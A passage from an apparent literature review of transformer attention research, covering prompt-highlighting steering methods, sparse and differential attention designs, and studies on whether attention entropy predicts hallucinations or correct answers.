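The scrambled message received the most attention but left the model's behaviour unchanged. It contained the same words as the message that worked best, so length or vocabulary can't explain the extra attention. Santana and Vico think surprising text attracts attention.

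The result shows that strong attention is not enough when the text has no usable meaning. Nobody varied the attention to the supportive message, so the result doesn't show whether that message would have worked equally well with less. The measurements also average over the heads of a single layer, so they could miss a few heads that responded to the meaning.

### Steering attention towards marked text

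The best evidence that added attention can change behaviour comes from methods that let a user mark part of a prompt as important. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, PASTA. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This increases the weight of marked tokens relative to unmarked ones by a factor of 100.

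To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks. They kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task, which left between 25 and 86 heads in LLaMA-7B. Two of the tasks were to answer in JSON (a structured data format) and to replace "he" and "she" with "they", with the instruction marked in both. The third was to name a person's occupation from a biography, with the opening sentence marked. The fourth was to use a new fact that contradicted an old one, with the new fact marked. The table gives LLaMA-7B's scores as percentages.

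| Measure | No steering | Heads chosen on the other tasks | Heads chosen on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Valid JSON with the right occupation | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Pronouns replaced | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Right occupation | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred to old | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

These gains are large, but steering also has a drawback, because attention given to an instruction is taken from the text it refers to. In GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also contained the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering every head of LLaMA-7B on the JSON task gave worse results than no steering.

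Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of the marked tokens instead of the weights. They first record how each head's keys for an answer change when the question in the prompt is relevant to it and when it is not. In the heads whose keys change most, they then strengthen the part of each marked key that lies along directions associated with relevance. In simplified form,

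k′ = k + g P k

where P keeps only that part of the key and g sets the strength. To test both choices, they replaced the learned directions with random ones, and then also steered all heads.

| Model and task | No steering | Full method | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new fact | 45.0 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 93.1 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 42.0 |
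| Gemma3-12B, new fact | 45.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 97.7 | 47.3 | 55.6 |

Even crude steering helped with the new fact, probably because the marked text contained the answer. Crude steering did serious harm in the pronoun task, where the model had to follow the marked instruction and also reproduce the unmarked biography. Selecting heads prevented most of that harm in Qwen3-4B but not in Gemma3-12B, where the directions mattered more.

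*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refined this method by learning directions from the difference between the relevant and irrelevant cases, which cancels out whatever the two share. It also gave each head its own strength instead of switching it on or off. For Gemma3-4B, the pronoun score rose to 89.1, compared with 81.5 for the method of Li and colleagues. Strengthening the marked tokens' values as well, which changes what the heads pass on, raised that score to 90.2 but lowered Gemma3-12B's score on the new-fact task from 98.9 to 93.4.

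All of these methods depend on a person who already knows which text matters. Their success shows that a model's output can depend on where it attends, but not that the model's own attention finds the important text. The low scores without steering on the new-fact task suggest that the model often makes too little use of that text.

### Why some boosts work and others don't

Selecting heads cannot be the whole explanation, because two methods steer every head and still improve results. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, boost marked text only where it receives less than a target share of attention, usually 10%. The boost added to its scores is

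B = ln(target share / current share)

If an instruction receives 2% of a head's attention, Venkateswaran and Contractor's method raises its scores by ln 5, or 1.6, which increases its share to 9.3%. If the instruction already receives 10%, the method changes nothing. On IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a minimum length, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 51% of prompts with this method, compared with 42% without steering and 44% with PASTA. All seven models in the study improved. Steering only one layer, or one head in one layer, often made the model do worse than it did without steering.

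*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison with relay-aware attention. It uses the same formula, with one constant for all heads and layers, but applies it to the tokens of an instruction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the boost raised the success rate from 86.0% to 92.5% for adopting a persona and from 69.3% to 88.0% for expressing an emotion, but not for question answering or avoiding toxic text. It also raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 59.4%, but adding a random vector to the model's internal vectors raised it to 82.5%, so that result is weak evidence about attention to the instruction.

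The choice of tokens probably explains much of the contrast with Dangal and Shakya's result. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a boost has an effect only if it favours some tokens over others. Boosting an instruction favours a small part of the prompt that contains what the model needs for the task, whereas boosting all function tokens favours no particular fact or clause, because they occur throughout the text. Spreading attention over an image has the same problem because the background gains as much as the object.

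An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Steering attention towards roughly the 5th to 25th passages substantially improved answers from the middle. Steering it towards all 30 with the same method helped mostly when the answer was at the beginning or end, and sometimes made answers from the middle worse.

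The strength of the steering may explain why steering every head failed with PASTA but worked in the later studies. Multiplying the relative weight of marked text by 100 turns a 5% share of attention into 84%, which leaves little for anything else. It also takes weight from the first token, where heads put attention they don't need, so heads that would have added almost nothing may now add information from the marked text. PASTA limits this damage by steering few heads, and Venkateswaran and Contractor limit it by setting a modest target for the marked text's share. Their method also fails when the target is high. When Guardieiro and colleagues raised it to 40% and asked the model to define art in a sad voice, the model wrote about its sadness without answering the question.

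Other differences between the studies could contribute. Guardieiro and colleagues used a larger model trained to follow instructions, and they chose the strength of the boost on separate examples of each task. Dangal and Shakya did neither. None of these studies boosted instructions, function tokens and random tokens by the same amount in the same model. That comparison would show how much depends on the choice of tokens alone.

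## Models trained to attend more sharply

Steering attention by hand works only if someone already knows which tokens matter. Other researchers have changed how models compute attention during training, so that the models have to learn which tokens to concentrate on.

Training a model to attend more sharply can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It can leave fewer links, meaning pairs of tokens with a nonzero attention weight in some head. It can make the links easier to read, so that a researcher can trace an answer through a handful of heads. And it can move attention to the text that the answer depends on. The first two can happen without the third. For example, a head that always put all its weight on the nearest comma would have few links and be easy to describe, but its attention would not follow content.

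### Sparse attention in text classifiers

Sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax from 2016, can give a token a weight of exactly zero. It returns the set of weights p that lies closest to the scores z:

sparsemax(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖²

The attention weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

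Part of the appeal was that a decision based on a few items should be easier to explain. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) objected that the items are internal vectors, not words. They tested this with an LSTM and a small transformer with two layers of one head each, on three of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used (film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and newsgroup posts).

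They first measured how sensitive each internal vector was to each word of the input, and computed the entropy of those sensitivities as a fraction of its maximum. A value of 0 means a single word determines the vector, and 1 means all words matter equally. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, depending on the model and dataset. Even when sparsemax leaves attention on only one vector, that vector can therefore depend on much of the text.

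Meister and colleagues then compared attention weights with the gradient-based importance of both the internal vectors and the input words. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Model and dataset | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reviews | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, sentences | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
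| Transformer, reviews | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, sentences | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Sparsemax made attention a better guide to which vectors mattered in five of the six cases. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a vector with zero weight cannot affect the output. For words, the agreement between attention and importance fell in four cases and rose clearly in only one. Meister and colleagues suspect that a model that can attend to only a few positions learns to spread information across positions differently.

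Their evidence supports the claim that sparse attention is no better at identifying important words, but the claim that it is worse is supported mainly by the results for the transformer and the film reviews. One of their results even seems to contradict the second claim. They also tested a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter λ, where a larger λ gives sparser weights, and report that word importance became more spread out as attention became sparser. But the correlations they give between λ and the entropy of word importance are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that importance became more concentrated. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparse attention helpful in 2020, using a different measure of explanation quality.

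### A task where the right location is known

Gradients only estimate which parts of an input matter. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built a task where they knew which part mattered. Each input was a mosaic of nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the correct label depended only on that photograph. The other eight showed things from seven other categories.

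Pandey and colleagues' model scored each photograph separately, turned the scores into attention weights, and classified the weighted average of the photographs. Its training data contained the labels but not the location of the relevant photograph. They compared five ways of computing or training the weights. One added a penalty on attention entropy to the training loss. Another, spherical softmax, squares each score and divides the result by the sum of the squares. Hard attention passes only one photograph to the classifier. The table gives averages over three training runs.

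| Method | Accuracy | Largest weight on the right photograph | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 1.03 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 1.06 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 0.07 |

The entropy penalty made attention about a fifth sharper by this measure but no more accurate. With spherical softmax, attention landed on the right photograph almost as often as with sparsemax, even though its entropy was slightly higher than with ordinary softmax. Lower entropy therefore can't explain why attention landed on the right photograph more often.

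Sparsemax's advantage also depended on the model's design. When the model averaged vectors from its sixth layer instead of the raw photographs, it found the right photograph 85.5% of the time with sparsemax and 86.2% with softmax. This version is closer to a transformer, whose heads also average processed vectors. On a simpler artificial dataset, the two were about equal (77.1% with sparsemax and 77.8% with softmax).

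The softmax model attended to the wrong photograph in a fifth of the mosaics but mislabelled only a twentieth of them. Pandey and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. With the photographs, for example, a model might score cars and birds above the background but planes below it. When a mosaic contains a plane, the attention then goes to irrelevant photographs, and the classifier learns to label their average as "plane". A model of this type reached 100% accuracy while attending to the right item only about 67% of the time.

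A powerful classifier can also learn the labels from an even average of all nine items, and training then does little to shift attention toward the right one. When the attention component and the classifier are both too simple for their tasks, their errors can cancel out. In all of these cases, the output depends on what the model attended to, but the heat map would mislead a person looking for the evidence.

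### Subtracting one attention map from another

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, brought the idea of sharper attention to language models with billions of parameters. They argue that ordinary transformers give too much attention to irrelevant context, which they call attention noise. In their design, each head computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

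output = (A₁ − λA₂) V

The model learns λ during training. Ye and colleagues compare this to noise-cancelling headphones, which remove sound that reaches two microphones alike.

Suppose A₁ gives the answer a weight of 0.4 and three irrelevant tokens 0.2 each, while A₂ gives the answer 0.1 and the others 0.3 each. If λ is 0.6, subtracting λA₂ from A₁ leaves the answer with 0.34 and the others with 0.02 each. If λ is 0.8, the answer gets 0.32 and the others get −0.04 each. The subtraction removes whatever the two maps share, whether or not the text is relevant, so training has to make them agree on the irrelevant tokens and differ on the relevant ones.

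Ye and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding sentences in a text, each assigning a "magic number" to a city. They compared a differential model with a standard one, each with three billion parameters. Both models retrieved the number every time when a text of 4,000 tokens contained one such sentence. When it contained six and the models had to retrieve two numbers, the differential model's accuracy was 85% and the standard model's was 55%. When the answer was at the end of the text, the standard model's attention scores during retrieval were 0.09 for the answer and 0.49 for irrelevant context. The differential model's were 0.40 and 0.01.

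This is direct evidence that changing a model's design can shift its attention to relevant text, and retrieval also improved. The 0.01 is harder to interpret because, if it is a sum of positive and negative weights, they could cancel out even if the model used many of the irrelevant tokens.

Differential attention also improved prediction in general. A differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched the loss that the scaling trend predicts for a standard model with 11 billion. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss was 3.062 with differential attention and 3.087 without it. This gain depended on an extra step that rescales each head's output to a standard size. Without that step, the differential model's loss was 3.122, worse than the standard model's. Adding the step to a standard model made almost no difference.

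### Negative weights

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own differential model because the original weights were not public. They found some support for the idea that subtracting one attention map from the other cancels noise. The two maps were similar overall but differed much more on the 5% of tokens with the highest attention, so the subtraction removed more of the attention to the other tokens.

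However, the resulting attention was not sparse. Except in the bottom layers, the differential model had fewer weights close to zero than a standard transformer, and its attention entropy was higher. A substantial fraction of tokens had negative weights, and these weights were relatively larger in the higher layers.

A negative weight subtracts a token's value from the head's output, so the token still affects the result. For example, in sentences where the model had to name the person who received something, differential attention gave the giver a negative weight, while standard attention gave the giver a high positive one. Kong and colleagues also report that, ignoring sign, the differential weights often resembled ordinary softmax weights. At least in those cases, the model attended to much the same tokens as with standard attention but used them differently.

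Ordinary transformers can do something similar with two heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads whose outputs point in opposite directions, so each pair acts like one head with weights A₁ − λA₂. A heat map of either head shows only positive weights, so it doesn't show the cancellation.

Researchers also disagree about whether subtraction is the useful part. *NDT* (2026) proposes that the two maps specialise in different aspects of the text and that a model should add them. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that subtraction reduces noise common to both maps from layer to layer, but amplifies the effect of input changes that push the maps in opposite directions.

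Kong and colleagues attribute the design's success to negative weights, less duplication among heads and smoother training. They also built a version for existing models that keeps the softmax and subtracts a learned transformation of a head's output from that output. It raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2, while other ways of training on the same data reached at most 61.9. About 90% of the gain came from two benchmarks, so the result is limited evidence that the benefits don't require subtracting attention maps.

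### Removing too much

Much of the "noise" in a standard model is attention to the first token and to punctuation, which earlier experiments found useful. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Integral Transformer* that differential attention removes too much. In their small differential model, an average of 41% of heads gave the start token a negative weight.

The alternative from Kobyzev and colleagues splits each head's queries and keys into several pieces, usually eight, computes a score from each piece, and averages the scores before the softmax. All weights stay positive. Because a dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pieces, averaging eight scores is the same as computing one ordinary score and dividing it by an extra √8, or about 2.8, unless the model encodes position differently in the pieces. Smaller scores give flatter weights,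 so the design is close to ordinary attention that starts training with its weights spread more evenly. This description seems simpler than the one Kobyzev and colleagues give, which is that the design averages out random fluctuations.

One study trained standard, differential and Integral models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same data and sorted their attention by type of token. The standard model gave the most attention to special tokens and punctuation. The differential model moved much of this attention to content words, but also to function words, numbers and symbols. The Integral model usually fell in between. Neither alternative singled out content words, and the comparison does not show whether the content words that gained attention were relevant to the question.

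In smaller models, entropy was lowest with standard attention and highest with differential attention. Entropy can't be computed from negative weights, so Kobyzev and colleagues removed them by subtracting the smallest weight from all the others. This makes weights near zero look larger, which raises the entropy. Kong and colleagues used absolute values instead and also found higher entropy, so the finding doesn't depend on the subtraction. But a model that loses its attention sink can have higher total entropy even if it attends more selectively to the rest of the text.

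On eight benchmarks, the standard model averaged 47.2%, the differential model 47.6% and the Integral model 48.9%. Kobyzev and colleagues conclude that models should keep some attention noise. The evidence for this is modest. The designs also differ in other ways, and about a quarter of the Integral model's gain came from MMLU, where all three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

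Their tests also partly replicate the work on differential attention, with less favourable results for long texts. The differential model scored below the standard one on 11 of 16 LongBench datasets, including all six on document question answering. The Integral model beat the standard one on 12. All the scores were low because the researchers had extended the models' context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens without further training. Ye and colleagues had trained their models on long texts before testing them at 64,000 tokens.

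In January 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues released a second version of their design that generates text faster and trains more stably. They removed the step that rescales each head's output. *Differential Transformer V2* explains that a head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens produces a very small average, which rescaling could magnify about 90 times, leading to huge gradients in large training runs. Rescaling also made it hard for a head to add almost nothing, which ordinary heads can do by attending to a sink and gated heads can do by closing the gate.

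### Cutting links from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed links more aggressively, starting from models that others had already trained. They gave every pair of tokens in every head a gate g_ij, which is either 0 or 1:

o_i = Σ_j g_ij a_ij v_j

During training, each gate opens at random with probability σ(q_i · k_j), so the same query and key determine both the attention weight and whether the link exists. The remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, and a head can close all its gates and add nothing.

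Training minimises the expected number of open gates as long as the model still predicts text well enough:

minimise Σ σ(q_i · k_j)  subject to  loss ≤ τ

This is an L0 penalty, which counts links regardless of their size. An ordinary penalty on softmax weights would make many weights tiny but leave the links in place. The training procedure automatically strengthens the penalty when the loss is below the target τ and weakens it when the loss rises above τ.

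Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo (seven billion). They allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the links remained, and in OLMo, 0.44%. In a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible links, so 0.22% is about five per head, or roughly ten per token across the model's 144 heads.

The remaining computation was much easier to trace. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by how much each affected the answer, then counted how many they needed to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. The original model needed 61 heads, and the sparse one needed nine. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

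The smaller circuits are separate evidence that the sparse models are easier to read, because the surviving links could have been spread over just as many heads. It is less clear what these circuits reveal about the original models. For each sparse head, Draye and colleagues compared the surviving links with the same number of strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5 to 10% were the same, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

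This affects how to interpret the missing 99%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The low overlap suggests that training reorganised the computation as well as removing unused links. Some of what the original model did through many weak links may now happen through a few strong ones, or inside the vectors at each position.

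Barez and colleagues describe an earlier case where a sparsity constraint moved complexity elsewhere. Researchers had made neurons compete so that each would respond to fewer concepts. Many did, but others still carried weak mixtures of concepts, which a later normalisation step amplified again. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### Where the surviving links go

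In the examples Draye and colleagues show, the remaining links fall on relevant tokens. A small sparse model trained on two-digit addition attends from each digit of the answer to the digits it has to add, then to the carried digit only when there is one. An otherwise similar model without the penalty also gets the sums right but spreads its attention over all positions.

When the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads that attend from the last position to "large" account for 80% of the effect. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to account for the same share. The keys at "large" also respond to features for "opposite", which suggests that the vector there already contains information about the task as well as the word itself.

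Most links to the first token disappeared in the sparse GPT-2. They were common only in the first three layers and almost absent from layer 5 onwards. This fits the view that ordinary heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to add. But because each gate multiplies a softmax weight, a head could still compute a large weight for the first token and then close the gate.

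In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained sparse and ordinary versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links and scored 0.919 on a needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 0.918 for the ordinary one. On finding a hidden passkey, the sparse version scored 0.922 and the ordinary one 0.925. The links needed for retrieval evidently survived, but removing the others did not improve retrieval. Differential attention, by contrast, did improve it in tests by Ye and colleagues, even though its attention was more spread out than a standard model's in later measurements.

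These tests use prompts where a person can easily tell which tokens matter. Sorting the surviving links by token type, as Kobyzev and colleagues did with attention weights, would show whether those links also favour content in ordinary text.

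## Whether attention entropy predicts correct answers

If sharp attention meant that a model was focusing on what matters, its attention should be sharper when it answers correctly than when it answers incorrectly. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison, mostly to find a way to detect hallucinations with little computation. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or that the supplied text doesn't support. The studies' results conflict, sometimes for the same model.

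Most of these studies report AUROC. For a score that should be higher for wrong answers, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

### Answers with and without a supporting passage

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models 400 ready-made answers from each of four datasets, about half of them true. Aiersilan measured the attention entropy of the last answer token in the first, middle and last layers, averaged over heads. The table shows the AUROC for the best of the three layers, with higher entropy counted as a sign of hallucination.

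| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a passage of relevant facts) | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

Entropy separated correct from incorrect answers well only on HaluEval-QA, the one dataset that supplies evidence. The other figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three layers, chosen after seeing the results. The models' internal vectors contained much more information about truth than their attention entropy did. On TruthfulQA, a linear classifier trained on the vectors of one middle layer scored 0.904 to 0.915.

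Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. But the HaluEval-QA signal comes from the first layer, where queries and keys depend only on the original token vectors and their positions. A first-layer head can match a name in the answer to the same name in the passage, but it cannot determine whether the passage supports the answer. The entropy could also differ because hallucinated answers are longer or end in a different kind of token, such as a full stop. Aiersilan does not compare entropy with a detector that uses only answer length and the type of final token.

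### Diffuse attention in some models and not in others

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, studied answers that the models wrote themselves. They used questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches, and had GPT-4 label the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention entropy was higher when the model hallucinated, and the difference was clearest in Llama. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly changed, but tokens attended more to themselves during hallucinated answers, especially in later layers. In most Llama and Mistral heads, tokens attended less to themselves during hallucinated answers.

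Jalilifard and colleagues conclude that hallucination is associated with impaired context sharing in all four models. "Impaired context sharing" covers both attention spread over too many tokens and attention that stays on the current token, so it would fit nearly any departure from the usual pattern. Their conclusion does not support a general link between sharp attention and correct answers.

They also trained a linear classifier to detect hallucinations, mainly from a measure of how much attention tokens share with other tokens. Adding entropy raised its AUROC by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, with an average gain of 1.5 points for Phi-4 and 0.8 for Llama. Entropy therefore helped more in Phi-4, even though that model's average entropy barely differed between right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that some heads became sharper and others more diffuse, so the changes canceled out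 in the average but were still useful to the classifier. Another is that the first measure already captured most of the useful information in Llama's entropy.

Length may account for part of the result in Llama and Mistral. Jalilifard and colleagues compute a joint entropy for each head's whole attention matrix. For a text of n tokens, this is

H_joint = ln n + (1/n) Σ_i H_i

where H_i is the ordinary attention entropy for token i. A longer text raises the ln n term directly, and it often raises the average as well. Longer answers also have more room for an unsupported detail.

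### Concentrated attention in wrong answers

A study from May 2026 points the other way. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention was from an even split over all T available tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_j a_j ln(a_j / (1/T)) = ln T − H

The divergence is 0 when attention is split evenly and reaches its maximum, ln T, when one token has all the weight. For Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the tokens of the answer, then trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, about 0.84 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K (mathematics problems).

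Attention tended to be further from uniform in wrong answers than in correct ones. The difference was largest among each answer's most extreme divergences from uniform, and it grew from the 90th to the 99th percentile. This fits the behaviour of retrieval heads, which mostly attend to the first token when a model hallucinates an answer.

The evidence for this direction is weaker than the AUROC figures suggest, because those figures measure how well the trained predictor performs, whichever direction is right. The predictor seems to rely little on extreme values, since AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.858 to 0.795 when van Dijk replaced each head's average with its maximum.

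Van Dijk also reports that extreme divergence falls on factual words, since 73% of the words in the top 1% were names of people, places and other entities. The analysis covered 1,445 words, so the top 1% contains about 15, of which about 11 would be names. Names made up 67% of all the words, so 15 words picked at random would include about ten names.

### HeadEntropy and the signs it gives to heads

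The most thorough attempt to predict correctness from entropy is a method called HeadEntropy, which Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*. It uses a variant of entropy called the 2-Rényi entropy:

H₂ = −ln Σ_j a_j²

Squaring makes large weights count for more. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.52 and H₂ is 0.65 nats, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary entropy.

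HeadEntropy averages H₂ over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. A logistic regression then estimates

P(correct) = σ(b + Σ_k β_k H̄_k)

where H̄_k is the average for head k, β_k is a learned coefficient and σ is the sigmoid. A penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero. Ostmeier and colleagues trained predictors for five Llama and Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the medical exam questions of MedMCQA. AUROC averaged 0.88. It averaged 0.86 for Lookback Lens, an earlier method that compares attention to the prompt with attention to newly generated text. When the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions, the averages were 0.76 and 0.70.

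These figures show that attention entropy contains information about correctness, but they don't show that sharp attention is better, because the coefficients can be positive for some heads and negative for others. Suppose head A has an entropy of 1 on right answers and 2 on wrong ones, and head B has the reverse. The average over the two heads is 1.5 in both cases, but a predictor with coefficients of −1 for A and +1 for B gives every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of −1, so its AUROC is 1. Ostmeier and colleagues found heads that contributed in each direction, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why.

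The theory concerns how sensitive attention weights are to changes in the scores behind them. If each token's score rises slightly, its own weight rises at a rate of a_j(1 − a_j). Adding up these rates gives

Σ_j a_j(1 − a_j) = 1 − exp(−H₂)

so diffuse attention is more sensitive by this measure. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training tends to disrupt sensitive patterns, and that the sharp ones which remain are more likely to reflect well-learned associations. They support this with OLMo2-1B, whose average entropy fell during training. But a sink that grows during training would also lower the average entropy, whether or not the model had learned the relevant facts.

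### Averaging entropy without training a predictor

A later version of the HeadEntropy paper tests more directly whether sharper attention predicts correct answers. The test averages attention entropy over all heads, with no trained coefficients, and always treats higher entropy as a sign of a wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over five datasets.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
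| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 |

This is the best evidence that wrong answers are associated with diffuse attention. The average of 0.741 was the highest of seven untrained scores, ahead of the model's stated uncertainty (0.654) and the entropy of its next-token predictions (0.642). But in Llama the result was close to chance, and next-token entropy did much better (0.723).

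The Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Llama does not. On TriviaQA and MedMCQA, this reasoning averaged about 200 to 520 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. If a difficult question leads to longer reasoning, the answer tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to, which tends to raise their attention entropy. The Qwen3 scores could therefore partly reflect the length of the reasoning.

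Training the predictor on one dataset and testing it on another gave an average AUROC of 0.74 in this version, no better than the untrained average. Training and testing on the same dataset gave 0.87. The coefficients for individual heads therefore seem to capture dataset-specific patterns, which makes them poor evidence that sharp attention has any general meaning.

Entropy also predicts errors before the model starts answering. HeadEntropy's AUROC, computed from the prompt alone, averaged 0.79 on TriviaQA and MedMCQA. Van Dijk got 0.77 from the prompt alone, compared with 0.87 from the answer. Some of the signal must therefore come from some kinds of question being harder for a model than others. On HotpotQA, where the prompt contains the evidence and attention to the right passage should matter most, the prompt-only figure was just 0.60.

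### Models with more diffuse attention that handle long texts better

A comparison of right and wrong answers from one model can't show whether models with sharper attention are better overall. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, made that comparison with OlmPool, a set of 26 models that have seven to eight billion parameters each. They trained all of them on the same 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long texts. The models differed mainly in four design choices:

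- whether to normalise queries and keys (QK normalisation)
- whether several heads share the same keys and values
- whether most layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens (sliding windows)
- whether the first stage of training uses texts of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

Scores on HELMET, the collection of long-text tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The number of harmful design choices in a model accounted for 67% of the variance in scores between models (R² = 0.67).

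Bertsch and colleagues measured attention on 100 long documents. Models that put more attention on the first 100 tokens, which they define as the sink, had better long-text scores, with an R² of 0.38. They also describe high attention entropy as a good sign, though the R² they quote is for sinks. If sharp attention showed a better grasp of the text, one would expect low entropy to be the good sign.

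QK normalisation links the two findings. It divides each query by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned factor γ, and it does the same to each key:

q̂ = γ q / RMS(q)

When a model applies QK normalisation to each head separately and γ is 1, no attention score can exceed √d_k. Smaller scores should make attention more diffuse, and Bertsch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues that found this. In OlmPool, however, QK normalisation was associated with both weaker attention sinks and lower entropy.

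That combination is surprising because a weaker sink usually raises entropy. If entropy fell anyway, the models with QK normalisation probably concentrated the rest of their attention on fewer tokens. But this did not help them find relevant text. When Bertsch and colleagues hid a needle in the documents, these models attended to it less after reading the prompt than models without QK normalisation did. Even attention to the needle was at best slightly correlated with long-text scores.

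These results don't show that diffuse attention or strong sinks cause better performance. QK normalisation could harm long-text performance in some other way while also changing the attention patterns. The size of its effect also varied. In one pair of models with sliding windows, adding it lowered the HELMET score from 53.7 to 46.3. In the Llama 3 design, adding it without moving the layers' other normalisation steps lowered the score only from 52.4 to 51.4, a difference that could come from the random starting values. Sliding windows also lowered scores and weakened sinks in the layers that can attend to the full text. But sinks aren't essential for long texts, since the gated models of Qiu and colleagues did well on long texts with almost no sinks.

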